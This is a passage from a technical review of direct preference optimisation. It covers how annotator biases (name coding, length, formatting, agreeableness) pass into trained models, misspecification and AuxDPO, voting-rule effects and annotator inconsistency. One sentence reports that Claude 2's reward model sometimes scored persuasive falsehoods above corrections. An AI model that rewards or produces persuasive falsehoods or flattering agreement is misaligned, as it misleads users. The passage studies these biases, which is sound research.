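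Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's loss with a squared error. The target log-ratio difference is 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1, so even a unanimous label multiplies the odds by no more than about 148. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. However, according to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), IPO limits how far the ratio between two responses can move, but not how far each response moves from its own reference probability. IPO also does not separate bias from quality, so it moderates the model's response to every label, including the accurate ones.

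### A bias planted on purpose

Ferrara and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew every annotator's bias, to find out how much of a shared bias ends up in a trained model. They started with 7,177 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored each response for quality, and signed most of the responses with invented names. The first names came from published lists that researchers use to study discrimination. Each name was coded as a woman's or a man's and as black or white.

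Sixty simulated annotators then voted, four on each pair. The chance of each vote depended on the difference in GPT-4's quality scores and on that annotator's bias towards woman-coded and black-coded names. Both biases averaged about 1.0 in log-odds, so a typical annotator would pick the favoured name about 73% of the time when the two responses were otherwise the same. The annotators were in three groups of 20. All three favoured woman-coded names on average, but one leaned against black-coded names.

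The reference models used each kind of name about equally often. The researchers then trained them with DPO at β = 0.1 and measured the probability each model gave to the different names at the start of the signature.

| Model | Woman-coded names | Black-coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 50% → 96% | 52% → 99% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 47% → 97% | 52% → 99% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 47% → 99% | 50% → 99.5% |

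The DPO-trained models also learned about quality from the same votes. With the signatures removed, a separate reward model scored their answers above those of the reference models. A developer who checked only answer quality would have concluded that training had gone well.

The group that leaned against black-coded names had little influence on the result. When the two responses differed on that attribute, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's implicit reward predicted this group's votes correctly 50% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 77% for the group most in favour of black-coded names.

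Even these models stopped well short of the optimum. Between responses that differed only in the gender coding of the name, the votes favoured woman-coded names by 0.95 in log-odds. Full optimisation at β = 0.1 would therefore have multiplied the odds of a woman-coded name by about 13,000, but in the Llama model they grew about 34-fold. The gap is hard to see in the table because a 34-fold increase already takes a nearly balanced model to 97%.

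The learning rate, as well as β, affects how much bias a model takes on. Ferrara and colleagues trained the small model twice through an adapter, a small set of added parameters, with the same data, β and number of steps. Raising the learning rate fourfold increased the probability of woman-coded names from 95.2% to 99.6%.

The strength of the bias in the votes didn't determine how far the model shifted either. The votes favoured woman-coded names more strongly than black-coded ones (0.95 versus 0.70), yet the probability of black-coded names rose further in the small model. Tokenisation may be part of the reason. Many of the black-coded names begin with the same fragment, such as "La" or "Ta", so raising the probability of one could also raise the others.

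These shared fragments also affect which names a user would see. When the balanced reference model generated signatures under ordinary sampling settings, 79% had black-coded names, because those settings discard options that are individually unlikely. After DPO, three names (Latisha, Latonya and Latoya) accounted for 87% of the signatures. As a share of all answers, including those without a signature, black-coded signatures rose from 70% to 85%, but randomly regrouping the same names often produced as large a change. The probabilities are therefore better evidence of the bias than the sampled names.

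The experiment tests the mechanism under favourable conditions, because the simulated annotators voted according to the same equation that the researchers use to describe bias. It does not measure how often real annotators favour one group's names.

### Length and formatting in real labels

To study real annotator biases, Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref, a public dataset that records who made each judgement. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons, with 227 annotators in all. Removing ties left 30,847 judgements. The researchers called a response long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and formatted if it contained Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and bullet points.

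| | Length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements in which the two responses differed | 58.7% | 26.4% |
| Odds that the long or formatted response won | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Change after DPO, 0.5B model | +96 tokens | +3.5 percentage points |
| Change after DPO, 8B model | +68 tokens | +0.7 percentage points |
| Extra reward accuracy where responses differed, 0.5B | 12.6 points | 6.6 points |
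| Extra reward accuracy where responses differed, 8B | 9.5 points | 6.7 points |

The reference models wrote about 289 and 310 tokens per answer, so DPO lengthened answers by a third in the small model and by about a fifth in the larger one. Annotators had favoured formatting as strongly as length, but the share of formatted answers rose by less than the uncertainty across repeated runs.

DPO had still learned the preference for formatting. The last two rows compare the model's reward accuracy, or how often it predicted which response annotators preferred, on pairs that differed in the attribute and pairs that didn't. For both attributes, the model was more accurate on pairs that differed, where it could use the attribute. An audit that only counted headings and bullet points in the model's answers would have missed the preference for formatting.

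Formatting may have changed so little in the output because few pairs differed in it. That can't be the full explanation, though, because each name attribute differed in only 36% of judgements and still rose to 96% or more. Formatting could also be slower to change because Markdown depends on many choices spread across an answer, and the question often determines whether a list makes sense, whereas a signature is a choice over a few tokens at a known place. Ferrara and colleagues didn't test this.

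Most of what the small model learned about the annotators through DPO concerned length. In another set of runs on the same data, the model's reward accuracy was 64% on pairs that differed in length and only 52% on pairs of similar length, where chance is 50%. Always picking the longer response would have given 73% accuracy on the pairs that differed.

The annotators may have been right to prefer long answers. A longer answer can be more complete, and nobody knows how many of the 96 extra tokens were useful. The comparison may also understate the effect of the annotators' preference. Ferrara and colleagues had first fine-tuned the reference models on the responses that most annotators chose, which tended to be the longer ones, so the reference models may have learned some of this preference before DPO began.

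### A bias needs a contrast

If both responses in a pair have an attribute to the same degree, any reward for that attribute cancels when DPO subtracts one reward from the other. Labels on such pairs would not show a bias about that attribute, even a strong one that every annotator shared. So what a model can learn from its annotators depends on which responses the developers chose to pair.

This helps to explain the results of *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which tracked models' stances on contested topics through each stage of training. The researchers took 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", on 11 topics from PRISM, a dataset of prompts by people in 75 countries, and reworded statements as questions. Models of 3 to 8 billion parameters answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated whether each answer supported, opposed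 or was neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%.

Supervised fine-tuning shifted the models' stances early, sometimes by a lot. One Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer on immigration after fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, instead made it 15 points more likely to give a supportive answer and didn't change how likely it was to give a neutral one.

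Preference training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF then changed stances much less. On the three topics Bhatia and colleagues tabulate, no stance moved by more than 13 points under DPO. Support for climate action rose by 20 points under PPO and by 27 under SimPO, a DPO variant with no reference policy. They describe the changes under all three methods as minimal, which is too strong for some of these changes.

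The researchers suspected that the labels contained little information about stances. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected responses took similar positions and differed mainly in length, tone and style. To test this explanation, the researchers had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts, and labelled the supportive response as preferred. DPO on these pairs raised the small Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points.

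When Bhatia and colleagues reversed the labels, the model moved towards opposing immigration, but opposition didn't become its main stance. They attribute this to DPO's link to the reference policy, which had rarely opposed immigration. Their explanation is consistent with the arithmetic of odds, since a multiplier that makes a common stance nearly universal can still leave a rare one in the minority.

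These results suggest looking for inherited bias in a DPO model's style and manner before its political opinions, at least when it was trained on a dataset like UltraFeedback. The responses in many ordinary pairs differ in length, tone and how much they agree with the user. A dataset with different pairs could teach a model different biases from the same annotators.

### Labels that conflict with another score

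Annotators' preferences do more harm when they favour a response that is worse by another standard developers care about. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, study this by giving each response a second score, such as its length or whether its answer is correct. They call a pair a conflict pair if the preferred response does worse on that score. They call the resulting change in a model constraint drift. It happens during a single training run and doesn't involve annotators changing their minds.

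They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on six datasets. The last column, taken from their experiment on the effect of conflict pairs, gives the change in expected length or in the expected rate of incorrect answers.

| Dataset | What decided the preference | Second score | Conflict pairs | Change after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness rating | Length | 57% | +20 characters |
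| TL;DR | Human choice of summary | Length | 58% | +1 character |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Detail of explanation | Correctness | 71% | +5.9 points incorrect |
| ARC (science questions) | Reward model's score | Correctness | 58% | +1.9 points incorrect |
| Math-Calc | Amount of calculation | Correctness | 56% | +2.6 points incorrect |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Safety | 2.5% | Slightly safer |

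The number of conflict pairs isn't enough to predict the direction of the change, because the other pairs push the opposite way. Liu and Yan therefore add up the score differences on each side:

ratio = total improvement across the non-conflict pairs / total worsening across the conflict pairs

A ratio below 1 means that the conflict pairs outweigh the rest. This interpretation relies on an approximation that holds best at the start of training, when DPO gives every pair the same weight. The ratio still predicted the direction correctly for all six datasets. The first five had ratios between 0.40 and 0.80, and PKU-SafeRLHF's was at least 1.

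Liu and Yan also tested whether the conflict pairs were responsible by reducing the pairs' weight in steps and training a new model each time. In the first five datasets, the drift became smaller with each reduction. When they removed the conflict pairs entirely, the drift reversed, and the expected rate of incorrect answers on GSM8K fell by 13.8 points instead of rising by 5.9. The models also learned less about what annotators preferred, since many of the preference labels were gone.

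These results are good evidence about DPO but weaker evidence about human annotators. The preferences in HelpSteer2 and TL;DR came from people, but the conflict there was over length, and the longer response may have been better. In the three datasets where DPO made incorrect answers more likely, the preferences came from a formula or a reward model. The researchers chose criteria, such as how detailed an explanation was, that could easily favour a wrong answer.

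The measurements are also indirect, because Liu and Yan calculated how the trained model divided its probability between the two responses already in each pair, rather than measuring the length or correctness of new answers. Their figures for ordinary DPO also vary between experiments, with increases of 20 and 59 characters on HelpSteer2 and of 5.9 and 12.9 points on GSM8K. The direction of the effect is the same each time, so it deserves more confidence than the size.

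### What offline training adds

RLHF shares most of this mechanism. An RLHF reward model fitted to the same 60:40 votes would learn the same reward gap of 0.405, and reinforcement learning with the same β would have the same optimum of 98%. The reward model behind Claude 2 showed a similar bias, sometimes scoring persuasive falsehoods above corrections. Changing the loss function doesn't remove the problem either. In Liu and Yan's tests on HelpSteer2, the drift was 59 characters for DPO, 74 for SimPO, 72 for another alternative called KTO, and 15 for IPO.

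Offline training has its own weaknesses, because the labels stay fixed while the model changes. Suppose annotators like longer answers up to about a page and find anything beyond that tedious. If the dataset contains only answers shorter than a page, the longer answer in each pair will usually win. A model trained on those labels may start to write two pages, and the dataset will have no labels showing that annotators dislike answers that long. Annotators could correct this if they saw the new answers and labelled them.

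Fresh labels wouldn't correct a bias that holds at every level of a trait. For example, if annotators prefer the more agreeable response however agreeable both responses already are, each new round of labels would reinforce that bias.

Public datasets also tend to contain responses from other models. The labels cover faults and merits that the model being trained may rarely show, and may not cover its own most common faults.

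Lanchantin and colleagues measured how much fixed data limits DPO on mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers, so the labels were almost free of bias. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 47.4% of the problems in the Math500 test before training and 53.7% after offline DPO. It solved 58.9% when the researchers generated new pairs from the latest version of the model every 100 steps. Generating them at every step brought no further gain.

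The offline version scored lower because its pairs had gone out of date. Its responses came from the same Llama model before training, so the difference can't be due to another model's writing. Offline training thus lowers the score even when the labels are right, though updating the pairs occasionally may recover most of the drop.

Online DPO also did far better than offline DPO in their experiment with ordinary user requests, but this doesn't show whether online training reduces bias. The same reward model, Athene-RM-8B, ranked the responses for both methods, so both could learn its biases. The researchers adjusted for length when they selected the trained models, and the AlpacaEval results also corrected for it, so longer answers alone probably don't explain the improvement. However, the researchers didn't test for other biases.

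Bhatia and colleagues compared how far the same labels moved a model under DPO and under PPO, which trains on new responses. With their strongly contrasting pairs, PPO changed support on immigration by no more than 2 points, while DPO raised it by 53. They attribute PPO's smaller shift to its penalty for moving away from the reference policy. But DPO's loss is derived from an objective with the same penalty, so the penalty alone can't explain the difference. Offline training alone can't explain it either, because SimPO is also offline and raised support by only 15 points. The strength of the penalty, the quality of the reward model and the amount of training could all matter. Bhatia and colleagues also report that a smaller β kept DPO closer to the reference policy, the opposite of what DPO's formula implies. This is another reason not to rely heavily on the comparison.

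RLHF lets developers look for bias before they train the language model. They can give the reward model two answers that differ only in length or in the name at the end, and see which one scores higher. DPO has no separate reward model to test. Developers can calculate its implicit reward for any response, as Ferrara and colleagues did to detect the preference for formatting, but only after the language model has begun to learn the bias.

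## Does DPO reproduce even what its annotators prefer?

DPO ought to recover what annotators prefer if they share no bias, never change their minds, and all judge by one reward function. This assumes that their only mistakes are the random ones the Bradley–Terry model allows, and that developers can collect as many labels as they like.

Rafailov and colleagues' derivation implies that DPO reproduces its annotators' preferences if the model can set the probability of each response independently of the others. Real language models can't do this, because the same parameters determine the probabilities of all responses.

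### A reward the model can't express

Each setting of a model's parameters gives it a particular implicit reward function. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, compare the set of all these functions with the true reward r*. If r* is not in the set, DPO is misspecified, because no parameter setting reproduces the annotators' preferences on every possible pair. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO, given unlimited labels, then settles on the function r in the set that minimises

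Σ n(y₁, y₂) × KL( P*(y₁ preferred to y₂) ‖ P_r(y₁ preferred to y₂) )

The sum runs over all pairs of responses. P* is the true chance that one response is preferred to the other, P_r is r's prediction of that chance, and n is the number of times annotators compared that pair. The KL term is zero when the prediction is right and grows as the prediction gets worse.

DPO therefore finds the closest reward function the model can express, giving more weight to pairs that annotators compared more often. If the model can express r*, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. If it can't, the counts determine which preferences DPO gets right, and collecting more labels in the same proportions doesn't help.

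Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and three possible responses, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities in the proportions

e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1

The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely. No value of θ makes both of them more likely than response 3, although both are better.

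Relative to response 3, the policy's implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, while the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. To match the annotators' preferences, βθ would have to be 1 for responses 1 and 3, −2 for responses 2 and 3, and −0.5 for responses 1 and 2. No single value fits all three pairs, so DPO has to compromise. If nearly all the labels compare responses 1 and 3, βθ ends up close to 1. The trained policy then predicts that annotators prefer response 1 to response 2 about 88% of the time, when they do so 27% of the time.

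The table works through the example at β = 1. The RLHF row assumes the reward model has learned the true rewards. The last method, AuxDPO, is Gopalan and colleagues' correction.

| Policy | Response 1 (reward 2) | Response 2 (reward 3) | Response 3 (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| RLHF | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |
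| AuxDPO | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |

DPO has made the best response the least likely and left the policy worse than it was before training, even though every label came from the true reward. RLHF with accurate rewards can't do worse than the reference policy, because it could always keep that policy and incur no penalty.

The imbalance in the labels doesn't have to be extreme. When annotators compare every pair equally often, DPO favours response 2 over response 1, as it should. It begins to favour response 1 when they compare responses 1 and 3 about 365 times and the other two pairs 100 times each.

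Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis assumes a large β, which keeps the policy so close to the reference that its implicit rewards change almost linearly with its parameters. Developers often use values around 0.1, where that approximation may be poor. The reversal in the three-response example doesn't depend on the approximation, because the gaps between the implicit rewards are exactly proportional to θ at any β. But the policy in that example has only one parameter, which makes it far more restricted than a language model. The example proves that clean, unlimited labels don't guarantee the right result, but it doesn't show how often real training goes wrong this way.

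The comparison is also generous to RLHF, since a reward model has a finite number of parameters too and may not learn the true reward. RLHF's advantage is that it doesn't require one network to express both the reward and the policy.

### What AuxDPO adds

AuxDPO relies on the fact that many different reward functions lead RLHF to the same policy. In the three-response example, adding 1.5 to the rewards of both response 1 and response 2 gives RLHF no reason to move θ away from the reference, because θ can only trade one against the other. AuxDPO therefore gives each response in the dataset an adjustable offset, δ, which can absorb the parts of the reward that the policy has no way to act on:

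loss = −log σ(implicit reward gap + δ_c − δ_r) + penalty

The subscripts stand for the chosen and rejected responses, as before. The penalty grows if the offsets would change the direction RLHF moves the parameters. With an offset of 1.5 on responses 1 and 2, the model can match all three comparisons at βθ = −0.5, and it no longer matters which pair annotators compared most, as long as they compare every response some of the time. In the table, AuxDPO does worse than RLHF because β = 1 is too small for the approximation behind the penalty.

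Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One test used MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model either on UltraFeedback, which contains ordinary chatbot prompts, or on MMLU-Pro questions with the correct answer as the chosen response. The figures are the percentage of separate MMLU-Pro questions that the model then answered correctly. DPOP is another variant of DPO.

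| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPOP | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

After DPO on UltraFeedback, the model did worse than before in biology, economics, health, history and law. AuxDPO improved its score in all of these subjects.

These results show that AuxDPO can outperform DPO, but not that it does so by fixing misspecification. Giving every response an offset also lets training fit an odd label without changing the language model, so AuxDPO might just be less sensitive to noise. However, AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when Gopalan and colleagues trained only the last layer or a small adapter. This restricts the model much more, so the result favours their explanation.

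AuxDPO needs two extra numbers for every pair in the dataset, which is few compared with the number of parameters in a language model. Computing the penalty is more demanding, because it uses the reference model's gradient for each response (how the model's parameters affect the response's probability). For large models, Gopalan and colleagues enforce the constraint only approximately, one batch at a time. They also had to add settings for the strength of the penalty and the size of the offsets.

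### Do trained models rank the pairs correctly?

If DPO learned its annotators' preferences, the trained model should predict which response they would choose in a new pair. Researchers measure this in two ways that can give opposite results. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, which depends on how far training has changed each response's probability. Ranking accuracy is the share in which the trained model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

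Suppose the reference policy gives the rejected response a log-probability 5 higher than the chosen one, and training reduces that gap by 3, to 2. The implicit reward is now higher for the chosen response, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy. But the model is still e² (about seven) times more likely to write the rejected response, so the pair counts as wrong for ranking accuracy.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that most of the leading preference-trained models of the time had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. The models also fell well short of the accuracy that the study derived for perfect optimisation of the DPO or RLHF objective. The paper attributes this gap to the DPO objective, which is poor at correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model.

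A model may have learned more than a low ranking accuracy suggests. Long responses tend to have low total probabilities, because each additional token multiplies the total by a number below 1. When annotators favour longer responses, a ranking by raw probability will often differ from theirs unless researchers adjust for length.

Gopalan and colleagues report a newer measurement on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of about 1,870 prompts with chosen and rejected responses. They give ranking accuracy as a percentage change from each model's starting point. After training on UltraFeedback, DPO raised accuracy by about 14% for each of the two Llama models and lowered it by 8% for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. AuxDPO raised it by 32%, 43% and 18% for the three models. However, IPO did better than AuxDPO when the 1-billion-parameter Llama model ranked MMLU-Pro answers after the same training.

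In Ferrara and colleagues' runs on real annotators' judgements, reward accuracy wasn't high either. It can't be expected to reach 100%, because annotators disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves.

DPO often improves models despite this, and Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, offer a partial explanation. They derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss without assuming that the Bradley–Terry model is true. They do assume that the chosen and rejected responses in each pair are independent draws:

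π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × (π_c(y|x) / π_r(y|x))^(1/β)

Here π_c(y|x) is how often y appears among the chosen responses to the prompt, and π_r(y|x) is how often it appears among the rejected ones. A response three times as common among the chosen as among the rejected has an implicit reward of log 3, or about 1.1, regardless of why it was chosen more often.

If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, π₀ and π_r cancel, so the trained model imitates the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a form of online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the model keeps generating new rejected ones.

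In their experiments, improving the chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, while varying the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. Models also did better when both responses in a pair were better but the quality gap between them stayed the same. This suggests that much of DPO's benefit comes from showing the model good answers, which can help even if the model learns little about how annotators would rank a new pair.

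The formula gives chosen and rejected responses equal and opposite roles, so it doesn't explain the asymmetry. Pan and colleagues argue that rejected responses often differ in ways that rarely occur among the chosen ones, and that these differences may not change the ratio much where it matters, though whether this holds depends on the dataset.

Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO doesn't change the probability of a good response that never appears in the dataset. This can't hold exactly for a real model, because its responses share parameters. But DPO still has no direct information about the missing response, so any change in that response's probability is a side effect of training on others. The three-response example shows that these side effects can move probabilities in the wrong direction.

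### When a majority wants a little and a minority loses a lot

So far, all annotators have shared one reward function. Now suppose that 70% of them prefer response A to response B by 1 unit of reward, while 30% prefer B by 5 units. Each person still follows the Bradley–Terry model. The share of votes for A is

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−5) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 0.514

whereas the average gain from choosing A over B is

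0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8

The labels narrowly favour A, but people are better off with B on average. DPO fits a reward gap of 0.055 in favour of A. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often and β = 0.1, DPO's optimal policy gives A 63% of the time. A policy trained to maximise people's average reward, with the same KL penalty, would give A 0.03% of the time.

The difference arises because each comparison counts as one vote, however strongly the annotator feels. Annotators in the minority already choose B more than 99% of the time when they stand to lose 5 units, so raising that loss to 50 would hardly change the labels.

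Average reward is a debatable goal. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) defend it on the ground that choices reveal only differences in reward. Developers can therefore compare how much two groups gain from a change, but not how well off the groups are to begin with. A rule such as "help whoever is worst off" requires knowing who is worse off to begin with. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards avoids this requirement, and they see no good reason to weight people unequally.

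Their argument is about what can be inferred from choices, not about what is fair. The Bradley–Terry model also measures how strongly annotators prefer a response by how consistently they choose it. An annotator who picks B 99% of the time might have a lot at stake, or might read more carefully than the others. In the second case, average reward gives extra weight to careful readers, and the 51.4% majority may be the better guide.

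### DPO ranks responses by their win rate

With more than two responses, DPO follows a rule that resembles the Borda count, a voting system in which a candidate scores a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Here, a response's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to an alternative drawn at random from the dataset. With unlimited labels and an unrestricted model, DPO's implicit reward ranks the responses to a prompt exactly by Borda count. Shirali and colleagues adapt this result from Siththaranjan and colleagues' *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

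At the minimum of the DPO loss, each response's predicted win rate against the alternatives in the dataset equals its actual win rate. Raising a response's implicit reward always raises its predicted win rate, so the implicit reward ranks responses by their actual win rates, or Borda counts. This ranking matches the annotators' own reward function if they all share one, but may not if their reward functions differ. Switching to IPO doesn't avoid this problem, because IPO uses the Borda count as its objective.

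Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of annotator.

| Annotators | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but DPO ranks them first because they win about 50.3% of their comparisons with either of the other lengths. At β = 0.1, DPO would increase the odds of a medium summary over a short one by only about 14%, but this still moves the model away from the two lengths that some people strongly want.

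A response's win rate also depends on which alternatives it is compared with. In another of their examples, half the annotators assign three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half assign them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. DPO ranks it highest when the third response makes up 2% of the alternatives in the dataset, but ranks the first response above it at 4%. This small change is enough because the first two responses are almost tied when annotators compare them directly.

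Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four answers as responses and estimated rewards separately for Republicans, Democrats and others. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely", while the Borda count was highest for the next answer up. A moderate change in the mix of alternatives altered the Borda winner. They chose this question to show a reversal, so it shows that reversals can occur with real opinions but not how common they are. Survey answers are also quite unlike pairs of chatbot responses.

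### How much average reward can a method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the worst case. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and suppose that

P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(s × (u(y₁) − u(y₂)))

where s measures how decisively people choose. (Gölz and colleagues call this number β, but it has nothing to do with DPO's penalty.) A method's distortion is the best average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in whichever population makes this ratio largest.

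The 70/30 population fits this model with s = 5. Response A is worth 0.2 to the majority and nothing to the minority, while B is worth 1 to the minority and nothing to the majority. The average utility is 0.14 for A and 0.30 for B, so a method that always picks A achieves less than half of the possible utility.

If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about s/2, or 2.5 when s = 5. The table compares the guarantees as s grows.

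| Method | No limit on departure from the reference policy | Limited departure |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about s, at most a multiple of s² | At least exponential in s, and unlimited for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About s/2 | About s/2 |

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) replaces the single reward with a contest between two policies, each trained to produce the response that annotators would prefer. The goal is a policy that no other policy within the permitted distance of the reference policy can beat more than half the time. NLHF loses DPO's main convenience, which is that training only has to fit one policy to a fixed set of labels, because it has to search for an equilibrium between policies.

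NLHF has the best possible guarantee, but it can still be wrong. In the 70/30 example, with only two responses and no limit on departure from the reference policy, it picks A, as the majority does. These are also worst-case results, so they don't show how much utility DPO loses on an ordinary dataset. Gölz and colleagues treat DPO and RLHF as equivalent because they assume that the model can represent any policy, an assumption that Gopalan and colleagues reject. A real model could have both problems at once.

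### What it would take to do better

No algorithm can recover the average reward from anonymous labels alone. If everyone preferred A by 0.055 units, A would win 51.4% of the votes, the same share as in the 70/30 population. The average reward would be higher for A, whereas in the 70/30 population it is higher for B. No number of labels on this pair would tell the two populations apart. Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any continuous model of choice with at least two responses and two types of annotator.

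Some methods avoid this problem by assuming that disagreement takes a convenient form. El Gadarri, Aouad and Farias, in *The Sign Estimator*, replace the usual loss with one that trains the model only to predict which response wins. They prove that, under assumptions they call mild, this ranks responses correctly by average utility. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) treats personal differences as noise around a common average, with the same distribution for every pair, but doesn't require the noise to follow the logistic curve. Neither method needs information about the annotators. But such assumptions would fail if a small majority had little at stake and a minority had a lot, and anonymous labels can't show whether this is the case.

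Developers can also keep track of which labels came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues show that two labels from each annotator are enough to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people. They then correct DPO's predicted vote:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) ≈ σ(Δ) + ½ σ″(Δ) × V

Here Δ is the average reward gap, V is its variance across annotators and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic curve. In the 70/30 example, Δ is −0.8 and V is 7.56. Under ordinary DPO, an average gap of −0.8 would give A 31% of the votes. The corrected formula gives 62%, and the true figure is 51.4%. The correction halves the error but overshoots because it is an approximation meant for smaller disagreements. It also requires developers to store annotator identities with the labels and train an additional model that predicts pairs of answers.

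With much richer data, a version of DPO can exactly recover the policy with the best average reward. Suppose that one annotator of every type labels every pair, and that all types are equally common. DPO then trains only on the pairs where all k types agree. This works because, under the Bradley–Terry model, when all k types agree, the chance that they agree on y₁ is σ(k × Δ).

Requiring every type to agree discards most of the data. If the 70/30 population consists of ten equal types, seven that prefer A by 1 and three that prefer B by 5, all ten would agree only about once in 10,000 times, almost always in favour of B.

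Shirali and colleagues prove that a direct method must discard the other 9,999 sets of labels if it is to be certain of finding the best policy, given enough data. Their proof covers losses that, like DPO's, depend on the two responses only through their probabilities under the trained model and the reference policy. With more than three types of annotator, any such loss that offers this certainty must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores and then use reinforcement learning. This uses all the labels, but it requires training and storing several reward models and loses the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

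Annotators could also compare more than two responses at a time. Pairwise comparisons can't distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent between A, B and C from one in which half the people firmly rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, because every pair splits 50–50 in both. Ranking all three responses would distinguish them, because B would come first a third of the time in the indifferent population and almost never in the divided one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) draws a related distinction between lasting differences among people and ties that annotators had to break because the form had no option for a tie.

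Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that three-way comparisons are necessary when developers don't know which types of annotator exist. According to the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they argue this because two-way labels can mix systematic differences between groups in a way that no analysis can undo without further structure.

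*DPO with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025 preprint) introduces EM-DPO, a method for finding hidden annotator types during training. Methods of this kind alternate between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each type and training a policy for each type on the labels, weighted by those estimates. Developers don't have to decide in advance which cultural or political differences matter, which is hard to predict.

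Three-way rankings take annotators longer because they have to read three responses instead of two, and most existing preference datasets contain only pairs. Training several policies also takes several times as much compute as training one, and developers then need to work out which policy suits each user. If they want a single model for everyone, they have to decide how to weigh the types, which ordinary DPO does by counting votes.

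## Do annotators' preferences change over time?

If an annotator prefers a heavily commented function to another one this year and reverses her choice next year, her preference may have drifted, or she may just be inconsistent. Distinguishing the two requires repeated judgments of the same responses, which most preference datasets don't include.

### Rating the same thing twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found two datasets in which some people had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. PRISM contains some exact repeats, but PluriHarms has only prompts with similar meanings, so the researchers used a lower similarity threshold there. They called two ratings by the same person inconsistent if the scores differed by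 at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs that one person rated | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs with inconsistent ratings | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's own rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference between the two ratings | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

In PRISM, a fifth of the pairs were inconsistent, yet the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. Both figures can be right only if the more consistent annotators supplied most of the pairs, so the 56.4% is based on less data than it seems to be. The average difference of 23.7 points is harder to accept. Even if every other pair were just under 15 points apart, the inconsistent pairs would have to be almost 60 points apart on average. Among the inconsistent exact repeats, the average gap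 was only 35 points.
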